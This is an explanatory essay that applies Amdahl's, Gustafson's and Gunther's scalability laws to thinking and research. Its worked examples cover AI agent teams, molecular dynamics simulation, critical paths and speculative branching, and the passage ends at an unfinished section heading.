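# Amdahl's and Gustafson's Laws Applied to Thinking and Research

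## The two laws, and what it means to parallelize thinking

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas from computer engineering that relate the number of processors working on a job to how fast they finish it. Under Amdahl's law, which dates from a 1967 conference talk, the part of the job that only one processor can work on limits the gain, however many processors are added. Gustafson's law, from 1988, covers the case where extra processors are used to do a larger job in the same time, and there the gain keeps growing. Both laws were originally about machines, but researchers have since applied them to human teams, teams of AI agents and research itself, where the workers are people or programs that think.

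Suppose a problem would take one good researcher ten years, and a thousand copies of that researcher work on it instead. If every step has to wait for the one before, the answer still takes ten years. If the work divides perfectly, it takes a thousandth of that time, a little under four days. If one copy alone must do a tenth of the work before the rest can be divided perfectly, the answer takes a year for that tenth and about three days for the rest.

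### Speedup, latency and throughput

Speedup is the time one worker needs for a job divided by the time N workers need for it, or S = T(1)/T(N). A worker can be a processor, a person or a running copy of a language model. Latency is how long one result takes to arrive, and throughput is how many results arrive per unit of time. Adding workers can raise throughput without reducing latency. If a thousand researchers each take on a ten-year problem of their own, they will deliver a thousand times as many results in a decade as one researcher would, but each result will still take ten years.

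Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, note that speedup can be defined as a ratio of either throughputs or latencies. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, proves that the two ratios are equal when one worker and N workers complete the same amount of work. The two ratios are therefore equal for the thousand problems taken as a batch, which would take one researcher ten thousand years. This result doesn't cover the wait for any single answer, which may matter more to a patient or a government.

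Thinking can be parallelized on at least three levels. Within a single mind, some steps of reasoning may run side by side, while others need the result of an earlier step. Several minds can share one task, such as a team writing a program. Many groups can also work in one field, often without talking to each other, and this adds a new kind of loss from duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the second factory can do what the first one does. But two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery and a mostly worthless copy of it. We can therefore infer little about one level from the serial fraction at another. A thousand minds may divide a task well even if each can take only one step at a time.

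### Amdahl's law

Set the time one worker needs for the whole job at 1. A share s of that time goes on steps during which only one worker can be active. This is the serial fraction, measured on the one-worker run. The remaining 1 − s splits evenly among N workers, so the group needs s + (1 − s)/N in all. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero while s stays fixed, so the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5% of the one-worker run is serial, the speedup can't exceed 20. A hundred workers give a speedup of 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6, so the last nine hundred workers raise it by less than three.

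The formula also applies when a tool, rather than extra workers, speeds up a job. If the tool leaves a share f of the job untouched, the total speedup cannot exceed 1/f, however fast the rest becomes. The forum post *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* uses the law in this sense: if a quarter of the job stays as it was, the whole job can become at most four times as fast.

Extra copies and extra speed are thus different resources. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replace each employee. Forethought counts this as 900 times the cognitive labor. But if serial steps take up 5% of the time one worker would need, 30 copies give a speedup of only 12.2. Faster thinking shortens the serial steps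 too, so it multiplies that speedup by the full 30, to about 367. Nine hundred copies at human speed would reach 19.6, and a single mind running 900 times faster would reach 900. These figures count only thinking, and Forethought reports that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck as well.

Gene Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, was arguing about where to put money and effort, a narrower point than the law's later reputation suggests. Amdahl (1967) observed that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions computers executed in ordinary use had been housekeeping, which manages and moves data. This work looked sequential, and Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might cut its share by a factor of two but hardly by three. Cutting the share to half of 40% would limit the speedup to 5, and cutting it to a third would limit the speedup to 7.5, close to the paper's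 own limit of five to seven times the sequential rate. Real physics problems also have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which Amdahl estimated would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly three to ten. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver 1.8 times the performance, whereas under a rule of thumb of the period, one machine with twice the hardware would run four times as fast.

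The 1967 paper contains no equations. The formula comes from the talk, in which Amdahl compared a fast single processor with the ILLIAC IV, a proposed machine where one instruction unit drove many arithmetic units. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl estimated a speedup of two to four for that machine despite its 64 processors, and the name "Amdahl's law" stuck after Willis Ware used it in a RAND report three years later. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl remembered a heated session in which nobody challenged the formula. Some of the audience did challenge the parallel fraction he used, since he had considered problems only up to 50% parallel.

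If half of the one-worker run is serial, no machine can exceed a speedup of two. Amdahl's later account includes a curve for a 256-unit machine on problems up to 99.44% parallel, and at 99.44% the same formula gives a speedup of about 105. The speedup depends almost entirely on the serial fraction, which is hard to know in advance. Amdahl never called the formula a law, and regarded it as an upper limit for a machine with one instruction unit running the operating systems of the day.

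### Gustafson's law

By the 1980s the formula had made many engineers doubt that machines with hundreds of processors were worth building. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) explained that a 200-fold limit amounts to assuming that at least 0.5% of a practical program is sequential.

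John Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories soon measured speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) blamed the pessimism on Amdahl's implicit assumption that the job stays the same size however many processors are used. He argued that hardly anyone outside academic research works that way. When engineers get a bigger machine, they simulate a finer grid or more time steps, and the time they are prepared to wait stays roughly constant. Loading the program, starting it up and reading the data take about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so almost all the added work can be divided among the processors.

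The algebra runs in the opposite direction from Amdahl's. Set the time that N workers need at 1, and let s′ be the share of it during which only one worker is active. This is again a serial fraction, but measured on the N-worker run. During the remaining 1 − s′ all N workers are busy, so one worker doing the whole of this larger job alone would need s′ + N(1 − s′). That is also the speedup, and rearranging it gives Gustafson's law, which Gustafson credited to E. Barsis at Sandia:

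S = N − s′(N − 1)

For a fixed s′, the speedup grows linearly with the number of workers, without limit. If 5% of a 100-worker run is serial, the speedup is 95.05.

Fixed-size scaling, which engineers call strong scaling, means adding workers to an unchanged job to finish it sooner. In scaled-size scaling, or weak scaling, the job grows along with the number of workers.

### Where the laws agree and where they part

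Suppose a literature review would take one person 100 days. Framing the question and writing the conclusions take 5 of those days, and one person has to do both. The other 95 days are reading, which any number of people can share. With 100 people, the reading takes 0.95 days and the whole review takes 5.95, a speedup of 16.8. If the team instead keeps the 100-day deadline and everyone reads for 95 days, the review draws on 9,500 days of reading. One person would need 9,505 days to produce that review, so the speedup is 95.05.

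The two laws give consistent answers because the 5% is a share of a different run in each. Five days is 5% of the 100 days the team spends on the large review, but only about 0.053% of the 9,505 days one person would spend on it. With that smaller fraction and 100 workers, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 95.05. Conversely, 5 of the team's 5.95 days on the small review are serial, or 84% of the 100-worker run, and Gustafson's formula with 84% gives 16.8. In general, a serial fraction s′ of the N-worker run corresponds to a fraction s = s′ / (s′ + N(1 − s′)) of the one-worker run.

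Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are the same formula written in two ways. In Shi's example, a program runs for ten seconds on ten processors, and six of those seconds are serial. Putting that 60% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6. But a single processor would have needed 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, so the serial share is only 13%, which gives the correct speedup of 4.6. Shi blamed nearly three decades of confusion on mixing up the serial share of the parallel run with that of the single-processor run, found the same mistake in Gustafson's own paper, and recommended that engineers quote times instead of percentages.

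The remaining disagreement is over what people do with the extra workers. Increasing the reading in proportion to the number of workers doesn't help someone who needs the small review, because the report still arrives on day 100. It draws on a hundred times as much reading, but whether that makes it better depends on the question. *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) describes a general law in which the divisible part of the job can stay fixed, grow in proportion to the number of processors, or grow at any rate in between. For example, if the 100 people do ten times the original reading, they finish in 14.5 days, and the speedup is about 66.

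Gustafson's straight line holds only if the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. That is roughly true of program loading but much less obviously true of thinking, because somebody has to take in what all the readers found. Suppose framing and writing up the large review took 500 days instead of 5. The team would then need 595 days for a job that would take one person 10,000, and the speedup would fall to 16.8, the same as Amdahl's figure for the small review.

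*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models AI-assisted work in which the serial part does grow like this. A task is a series of decisions. AI agents handle the routine ones, but a constant share are novel enough to need a human, who must also check the output. Human effort therefore rises in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort per decision (from 0.84 units to 0.36 in one pair of simulations), but total effort still grows in proportion to task size. The simulations are built on the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that real work behaves this way. Liang offers Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since agents can take on more routine problems in the same time even when they can't speed up a novel one.

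### The cost of coordination

Both laws treat dividing the work as free. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, first published in 1993, adds a price for it:

S = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The coefficient α stands for contention, the time workers lose queuing for something they share, and β stands for coherency, the time they lose keeping their separate versions of things consistent. Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*, from Gunther's firm, contrasts these two losses with concurrency, the ideal case in which every added worker contributes fully. When β is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with α in place of s. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) classifies computing jobs by these losses. Searching text in parallel causes neither, since no searcher alters what the others see, while tasks that must take turns cause contention. Gunther puts jobs that update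 shared records, such as online reservations, in the worst class, where both losses occur.

Gunther derives the contention term, α, from a queue of broken machines waiting for one repairman. The same arithmetic fits a research group with one supervisor. If each researcher works alone for 19 hours and then needs an hour of the supervisor's time, α is 1/20, and the group can never produce more than 20 times as much as one researcher, however many people it has. Gunther also proves that Amdahl's law describes the worst arrangement, in which everyone joins the queue at once. If twenty researchers all need the supervisor at the same time, their speedup is 10.3. If they stagger their visits perfectly, nobody waits and the speedup is 20. Good scheduling can therefore help a group reach that limit with fewer people, but it can't raise the limit because the supervisor is already busy all the time.

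Coherency delays are worse because they grow with the number of pairs of workers. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Speedup therefore peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) workers and then declines. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the maximum speedup is about 9, reached with 31 workers.

| Workers | Amdahl (5% of the one-worker run is serial) | Gustafson (5% of the N-worker run is serial) | Universal Scalability Law (α = 0.05, β = 0.001) |
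|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.55 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95.05 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950.05 | 0.95 |

In the last column, a hundred workers are slightly slower than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. Gunther likens the coherency term to Brooks's law, Frederick Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

The decline matters less than the peak, because a manager who knows the curve can keep the speedup of 9 by using only 31 of the thousand workers. The size of β also depends on how a group organizes itself. Hamann and Reina observe that the squared term corresponds to every worker interacting with all the others, or with a constant fraction of them. Many organizations exist largely to prevent that much interaction. The blog essay *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* therefore advises leaders of growing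 companies to involve as few people as possible in each decision.

Measured speedups can hint at whether serial work or coordination is limiting the gains. If the serial part is the only obstacle, solving Amdahl's formula for s should give the same answer at every N. If coordination takes up more and more time as N grows, the answer should rise. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that run long series of machine-learning experiments. On one task, each experiment finished 1.52 times faster with two graphics processors than with one, and 2.18 times faster with four. Those figures imply serial fractions of about 32% and 28% of the one-processor run, with no sign of a rise. The paper also attributes the limit to serial work, because the language model's reasoning in each experiment takes as long as it did before. The serial fractions imply a maximum speedup of between 3.2 and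 3.6.

However, this fit uses only two data points and was made after the results were known. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) complain that this kind of back-solving is widespread in the literature on AI systems. They call their own Amdahl-style formula for AI agents a back-of-envelope model and say the main open task is to test such formulas on predictions.

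### What must be true of a mental task

These formulas were made for computer programs, whose steps an engineer can list and time. Applying them to thinking requires assuming that the task has separable steps, its goal stays fixed, and the workers are comparable.

Separability also requires that the pieces can be put back together. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual condition, that division of labor is worthwhile when a group can usefully split a task into subtasks and recombine them, and holds that complex real-world problems often allow this. Knowing the dependencies beforehand helps a great deal. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models using twenty programming subtasks whose dependencies were specified in advance. They acknowledge that in real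 settings a team must infer the dependencies or discover them along the way. This is normal in research, where the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last one, so nobody can state the serial fraction until the work is over. A single fraction is a crude description in any case, and computer scientists often replace it with a job's work (its total number of steps) and span (its longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before).

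The serial fraction also depends partly on the surroundings. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) adapted Amdahl's law to AI agents cooking soup together in a video game. Their version limits how many agents can do each subtask at once, based on the number of pots and the width of the passages. If a quarter of the work happens at a single pot, adding a second cook gives a speedup of 1.6. With a second pot, the speedup rises to 2, even though the recipe is the same. Similarly, having only one microscope can limit how much a laboratory gains from adding researchers.

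A fixed goal matters because speedup compares two ways of doing the same job. Liang's model assumes that the human knows the intended result from the start. Liang grants that in exploratory work people form their intentions as they go, which requires them to stay even more involved in the task. An agent that learns on the job also departs from the model, but it reduces the human's work. If it learned fast enough for the novel share of decisions to fall in inverse proportion to time, the effort of specifying the task would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

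Shi adds the stricter requirement that one worker and many take the same total number of steps. Some methods fail this requirement. In a naive sort, for example, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length, so splitting a list of 1,000 items into ten lists of 100 reduces the comparisons from about a million to about 100,000, not counting those needed to merge the lists. Ten workers who split the list this way will appear to gain far more than tenfold, but most of that gain comes from the better method, which one worker could have used alone. Shi's remedy is to compare a group with the best single-worker method available. Likewise, a research team that seems to outperform the sum of its members may owe the gain to a method that one member could have used alone.

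The requirement that workers be comparable is the easiest condition to meet with software and the hardest with people. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues used identical copies of one model in each team. People differ, so the time "one worker" needs depends on the worker, and some jobs can't be done by one worker at all. Hamann and Reina cite an experiment in which three robots, physically joined, crossed a gap that no single robot could bridge. One robot would never finish, so the speedup has no finite value. They attribute gains of more than N-fold from N workers to workers that bring something besides labor, such as extra memory in a computer or extra traction in a robot. Teams of people who know different things may gain in the same way. A thousand copies of one researcher would supply a thousand times the labor but, at least at first, no more knowledge than the original has.

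## What scientific computing shows about serial steps

*Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes in full the experiment on which Gustafson based his argument. The experiment used an NCUBE/ten, a machine with 1,024 processors, each with its own 512 kilobytes of memory and direct links to ten others in a pattern called a hypercube. The processors could share information only by sending messages. The researchers ran three programs typical of Sandia's engineering work. One followed a wave around a barrier, one simulated an unstable flow of gas, and one calculated how a beam bends under a load.

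Each program divided a grid of points among the processors. In the fixed-size tests, the group spread one grid, small enough to fit in a single processor's memory, over more and more processors. In the scaled-size tests, every processor received a grid of that size.

| Program | Fixed-size speedup | Serial fraction (one-processor run) | Scaled-size speedup | Serial fraction (1,024-processor run) | The same, as a share of the one-processor run |
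|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 0.06% | 1,020 | 0.34% | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 0.1% | 1,019 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

Even the fixed-size speedups were more than twice the 200 that Karp had asked for, so the group would have won the bet without enlarging the problems. These speedups fit Amdahl's law well, with a serial fraction far below the several percent that people often assumed for scientific programs. Denning nevertheless recalls newspaper stories suggesting that the group's result had disproved the law. The mix-up that Shi found in Gustafson's shorter paper probably added to the confusion, since the serial share given there, 0.4 to 0.8%, would limit the speedup to at most 250 if it described the one-processor run.

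Very little of the measured "serial fraction" was strictly serial work. The small wave problem took 12,780 seconds on one processor and 20.0 seconds on 1,024, compared with 12.5 seconds if the work had divided perfectly. Of the 7.5 seconds lost, 4.2 came from the inefficiency of very short program loops (each processor had only 36 grid points), 2.6 from messages, and 0.7 from loading the program and handling input and output. The group calculated the 0.06% from the speedup.

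Solving Amdahl's formula for the wave program's other runs gives a serial fraction of about 0.05% at both 64 and 256 processors, and for the other two programs the fraction falls slightly as processors are added. So there is no sign of a coordination overhead that grows with the number of pairs of processors. This is because each point on the wave's grid depends directly only on the points next to it, so each processor exchanged data with four neighbors, however many processors there were.

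### Why simulation through time is a chain

Gustafson and colleagues couldn't run the largest wave problem on one processor because its 340 megabytes of data wouldn't have fit. They calculated the speedup from the share of time the processors spent on useful work, and estimated that one processor would have needed about five months to solve the problem, which took the full machine just over three and a half hours.

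However, the large run simulated only 1/32 as much physical time as the small one. Its grid was 32 times finer in each direction, and a finer grid requires proportionally shorter time steps, but the group kept the number of steps the same. Simulating the full period would have taken 32 times as many steps, or nearly five days. The speedup would still have been about 1,020, since one processor would also have needed 32 times longer. But the engineer's waiting time, which Gustafson's argument holds roughly constant, would have grown from hours to days. More processors can handle a finer grid, but they can't start a time step until the previous one has finished.

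Molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of individual atoms, is a severe case of this problem. At each step, the computer calculates the force on every atom from the current positions, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats. Swinburne (2024) explains in *ParSplice* that each step has to be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) because atoms vibrate trillions of times per second. Many events of interest in biology, such as protein folding, take microseconds to seconds. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a single millisecond takes a trillion steps.

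*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collects the fastest published step rates since 1964. The record rose about tenfold per decade from 1970 to 2005, along with processor clock speeds, but it has hardly risen on general-purpose machines since 2010. The table below combines these figures with one from *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the widely used simulation program GROMACS. The rows are only roughly comparable because the materials and force calculations differ.

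| Machine | Simulated system | Reported rate | Time to simulate one millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier supercomputer | Small piece of metal | Under 0.3 microseconds a day | Over 9 years |
| Four Nvidia H100 processors running GROMACS | Liquid, 45,000 atoms | 1.65 microseconds a day | About 20 months |
| Anton 3, built for molecular dynamics | Biomolecules, 24,000 atoms | 980,000 steps a second | About 12 days (1-femtosecond steps) |
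| Cerebras wafer-scale chip | Metal, 200,000 atoms | 1,144,000 steps a second | About 10 days (1-femtosecond steps) |

The Frontier supercomputer can simulate trillions of atoms at once, but its simulation of a small piece of metal reaches top speed on just one of its roughly 75,000 graphics chips. Using the other chips allows it to simulate a larger piece, but doesn't make the simulation run any faster.

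Adding processors to an unchanged simulation helps up to a point. Doijade and colleagues simulated 720,000 atoms on one, two, four and eight groups of four processors. Two groups ran at 84% of perfect efficiency, four at 55% and eight at 32%, so eight times the hardware made the simulation about 2.6 times as fast. The implied serial fraction of the one-group run rises from 19% to 27% to 30% as groups are added, a sign of coordination overhead. Doijade and colleagues attribute the losses to both communication delays and idle hardware, since a modern graphics processor with fewer than about 10,000 to 25,000 atoms doesn't have enough work. Fluid simulations have a similar limit: according to *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022), for two decades most have stopped getting faster with extra processors once each core has fewer than about 10,000 to 15,000 grid cells.

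Every step in these simulations contains thousands of force calculations that can run in parallel, so there may be no moment when only one processor can work. The large number of steps limits the speed, because each step takes at least as long as the processors need to exchange their results.

Independent runs parallelize almost perfectly because they exchange no data. *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson, 2025) cites Folding@home, a project that has gathered millions of short simulations from volunteers' computers. Researchers combine such runs with statistical methods called Markov state models. They sort the molecule's shapes into states, count how often the runs jump from one state to another, and use the counts to calculate how long the slow changes should take.

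Whether many short simulations can replace a long one depends on how the simulated event unfolds. Suppose a protein changes shape at random, on average once per millisecond. A thousand runs of one microsecond each add up to a millisecond and will catch about one change, as a single one-millisecond run would. But if the change goes through ten stages that each last 100 microseconds, no one-microsecond run will cover it from beginning to end. Researchers would have to start new runs where earlier ones stopped, so those runs would have to happen one after another.

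### Three ways to shorten the chain

The most direct approach is to make each step faster. D. E. Shaw Research designed the Anton 3 supercomputer solely for molecular dynamics. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes its special circuits for the forces between pairs of atoms, its separate calculator for chemical bonds, and its fast links between chips. In the paper's benchmarks, Anton 3 ran over 100 times faster than general-purpose machines, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which operates one for biomedical researchers, gives a similar factor. Anton 3 is less flexible than those machines because its hardware is built around one family of force calculations.

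The Cerebras chip is programmable, and it is fast because its 850,000 cores sit on a single silicon wafer, where neighboring cores can exchange a message in one clock cycle. A complete simulation step takes only 743 cycles. Even on this chip, Perez and colleagues found that using four cores per atom instead of one raised the step rate by just 63%. Faster hardware doesn't reduce the number of steps, so simulating a millisecond still takes a trillion steps.

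Parallel-in-time methods work on several stretches of the simulated period at once. The best known is parareal, which dates from 2001. A fast, rough solver first runs through the whole period and gives each stretch a provisional starting point. Then the processors simulate the stretches accurately at the same time, one stretch each. The end of each stretch won't quite match the start of the next, so the rough solver carries corrections forward through the later stretches, and these steps repeat until the mismatches are negligible.

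With N stretches and K rounds, the speedup can't exceed N/K, because each round takes at least as long as simulating one stretch accurately. If a hundred processors need five rounds, the answer arrives at most 20 times sooner, and the rough solver's own serial work reduces that further. Those five rounds can also involve up to five times as much accurate simulation as one processor would have needed. If the rough solver is too inaccurate, K approaches N and the speedup disappears.

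ParSplice, the method Swinburne discusses, applies a related idea to molecules. A molecule often stays near one shape for so long that its earlier history no longer affects what it does next. Processors can therefore generate short segments of motion ahead of time, and the program joins a segment that ends in one shape to another that starts there. The joined segments form a statistically valid long history, although no processor simulated it from start to finish. This works best when the program can predict which shapes the molecule will take next. Perez and colleagues caution that accelerated methods of this kind can lose efficiency on systems with complicated motion, or require a lot of prior knowledge about them.

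The third approach is to replace many small steps with one large one. Viguera Diez and colleagues trained a neural network called TITO on ordinary simulations of small molecules and peptides (here, chains of four amino acids). Given a molecule's current shape, TITO generates a plausible shape for a chosen later moment, up to nanoseconds ahead. A nanosecond contains a million femtoseconds, but each jump takes far more computation than an ordinary step. The reported speedups reach 15,000-fold.

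TITO's results closely matched conventional simulation for most new molecules similar in size to those in its training data, both in the shapes the molecules took and in how quickly they changed shape. In one case it found a stable shape that the reference simulation had missed and that much longer simulations confirmed. It did worse on larger peptides. With eight amino acids, the agreement was only qualitative, the molecules became slightly too compact, and small errors built up until long runs became unstable.

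Weather forecasting has taken this approach further, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts putting a learned model into routine use in February 2025. The model advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, whereas conventional models advance a few minutes at a time. In both fields, the steps must still follow one another, but there are far fewer of them. Part of the saving also comes from the work done beforehand to produce the training data. TITO's training simulations each covered only nanoseconds and could run independently on different computers.

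### What carries over to thinking

The serial fraction depends on the method and the goal. The 1988 group took 61 seconds to load a program onto 512 processors one at a time, but only 1.3 seconds when each processor that had received the program helped pass it on. A chemist who wants the position of every atom after a millisecond may need to simulate the whole chain of steps, but one who wants to know how often a protein folds can often use short runs. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that simulating many interacting bodies is inherently serial in general, but they grant that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation.

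A shortcut may not always exist. Viguera Diez and colleagues note that after decades of work on lengthening the ordinary time step, it is still on the femtosecond scale. Anyone estimating how far a task can be parallelized should therefore state which methods they are assuming. The estimate may stay accurate for a long time before a new method makes it obsolete.

Some of this applies fairly directly to reasoning. If each step of an argument uses the result of the last, extra people can examine each step more thoroughly but can't start on the tenth before someone has done the ninth. They can make separate attempts at the whole problem, like an ensemble of runs. They can also guess an intermediate result and work onward from it while a colleague checks the guess, much as in parareal. An experienced mathematician who recognizes the type of problem can skip steps that a student has to write out.

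Thinking differs from simulation in a few ways, and not all of them make it easier to parallelize. A simulation has to go through its steps in order because the question is what happens along the way or at the end. A person looking for a proof can work backward from the conclusion or try an idea on a hunch, and can check a finished proof without repeating the search that led to it. In these respects, thinking should be easier to parallelize than molecular dynamics.

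On the other hand, each grid point in the 1988 machine's physics problems had a fixed set of neighbors, which kept coordination overhead low. In research, a finding in one part of a project can matter to any other part. Shortcuts are also harder to find. TITO was trained on many simulations that the slow method had already produced, but still became unreliable on peptides twice as long as those in its training data. Researchers facing a new question usually have fewer solved examples to learn from, and those examples may resemble the question much less.

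## Dependency graphs and the longest chain of steps

The molecular simulations stopped getting faster even though each time step had thousands of calculations to share out. A serial fraction describes a job like that badly. Suppose a job consists of two separate ten-day chains of steps, and neither chain can be divided between people. Two people can both work the whole time, so the serial fraction is zero and Amdahl's formula sets no limit on the speedup. But a third person couldn't help, so the speedup can't exceed two.

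A dependency graph represents such cases with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to any step whose result it needs. The work, T(1), is the total time of all the steps, which is how long one worker would need. The span, T(∞), is the total time along the longest chain of arrows, which is how long an unlimited number of workers would need. For the two people above, the work is 20 days and the span is 10 days.

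Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with sudoku. Solvers can fill in many of the blanks in a stack of easy puzzles independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on one another, so a solver has to reason through them in order. The two may involve the same amount of work, but extra solvers speed up only the stack.

### Brent's theorem

N workers can't finish sooner than T(1)/N, because in an hour they complete at most N hours of work. They also can't finish sooner than T(∞), because the steps on the longest chain have to happen one after another.

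There is an upper limit too, provided that nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. Computer scientists call this greedy scheduling. Divide the elapsed time into hours when everyone is busy and hours when somebody is idle. If somebody is idle, every step that is ready must already have a worker. The longest remaining chain begins with a step that is ready, so that chain gets an hour shorter. The hours with an idle worker therefore can't add up to more than the span. At worst they add up to the whole span with only one person working, and all N workers share the rest of the work evenly. Together, these limits give

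max(T(1)/N, T(∞)) ≤ T(N) ≤ T(∞) + (T(1) − T(∞))/N

The upper limit is usually called Brent's theorem, after a 1974 paper by Richard Brent on evaluating arithmetic expressions. This limit is less than twice the lower limit, so a greedy group takes less than twice as long as the best possible schedule. This guarantee assumes that any worker can do any step and that handing over a result takes no time.

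Dividing the work by the upper limit gives Amdahl's formula again, with T(∞)/T(1) in place of s. Here the formula gives the least speedup a greedy group can get. The group gets only this speedup if everyone works on the independent tasks first and leaves the long chain until the end. If someone starts the chain on the first day while the others do the independent tasks, the speedup can be much closer to N, but it can't exceed T(1)/T(∞).

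### A small research project

Suppose a group of AI agents has to read earlier papers, run three independent experiments, analyze the results, run a follow-up experiment that depends on the analysis, and write a report. Several agents can share the work in each stage, but each stage has a chain of steps that they have to do one after another.

| Stage | Work (agent-days) | Longest chain inside the stage (days) | Waits for |
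|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 16 | 2 | Nothing |
| Experiment A | 16 | 6 | Reading |
| Experiment B | 16 | 5 | Reading |
| Experiment C | 16 | 4 | Reading |
| Analysis | 10 | 4 | All three experiments |
| Follow-up | 20 | 5 | Analysis |
| Writing | 6 | 3 | Follow-up |

The work takes 100 agent-days in total. The longest chain of steps is the reading, experiment A, the analysis, the follow-up and the writing, which together take 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed 5. Eight agents need at most 20 + 80/8 = 30 days, and they can't finish in under 20. Adding 92 more agents would save at most 10 days.

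Project managers have used the same idea, called the critical path method, since the late 1950s. The critical path is the longest chain, and a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project. Experiment B can run one day late and experiment C two days late without delaying the project. Shortening a step on the critical path helps only until another path becomes the longest. If the agents cut experiment A from six days to two, the project would finish only one day sooner, because it would then be waiting for experiment B.

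### Splitting steps and reformulating the problem

A step often waits for an earlier result that only part of the step needs. Half of the writing in the example might be the introduction and the description of methods, which an agent could draft while the follow-up is running. Separating that half from the rest reduces the span from 20 days to 18.5 and raises the maximum speedup from 5 to 5.4, without adding any work.

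Reformulating a problem can greatly shorten its longest chain of steps. Adding up 1,024 numbers one after another takes a chain of 1,023 additions. If workers instead add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, they finish in ten rounds. The total is still 1,023 additions, but the maximum speedup rises from 1 to about 102. This works because the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, but most arguments can't be regrouped so freely.

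Asking for a less detailed answer may also help. Liu and colleagues give the example that a computer can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and finding them is much harder as far as anyone knows. They also warn that a shorter chain can require far more computation. For example, a neural network with fewer successive layers can need exponentially more units in each layer.

### The cost of speculation

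A group can also save time by starting later steps before the earlier results are known. In the example, agents could prepare a follow-up for each likely outcome of the analysis and discard the ones they don't need. This speculation shortens the wait but adds work, and how much it adds depends on how far ahead the group looks.

A project might involve 20 decisions in a row, each requiring one task, such as an experiment, with two possible results that determine the next task. Doing only the necessary tasks takes 20 rounds, with one task in each. To cover two decisions in one round, a group has to do three tasks: the first task and both of the tasks that might follow it. Covering k decisions in one round takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 tasks.

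| Decisions covered in each round | Rounds | Tasks in each round | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

Speculating two decisions ahead halves the time for 50% more work, but the extra work rises steeply when a group looks further ahead. Each doubling of the number of workers lets the group look only about one decision further, so the speedup grows with the logarithm of the group's size. About a thousand workers give a speedup of 10, and about a million give 20. With ten possible results per task instead of two, looking five decisions ahead would take 11,111 tasks in each round.

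Good guesses reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the group can predict each result with 90% accuracy, and in each round it does only the five tasks on the path it considers most likely. On average, about 4.1 of those five tasks will be useful, so the project takes about five rounds and 25 tasks, compared with four rounds and 124 tasks for covering every possibility. If the predictions are no better than coin tosses, the project takes about ten rounds and 52 tasks. Speculative decoding, a method of speeding up language models, also relies on guesses that take little compute and are usually right.

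All of this assumes someone can list the possible results in advance. Researchers can plan follow-ups for a drug trial's success or failure, but not for a side effect nobody has thought of.

### When the graph emerges during the work

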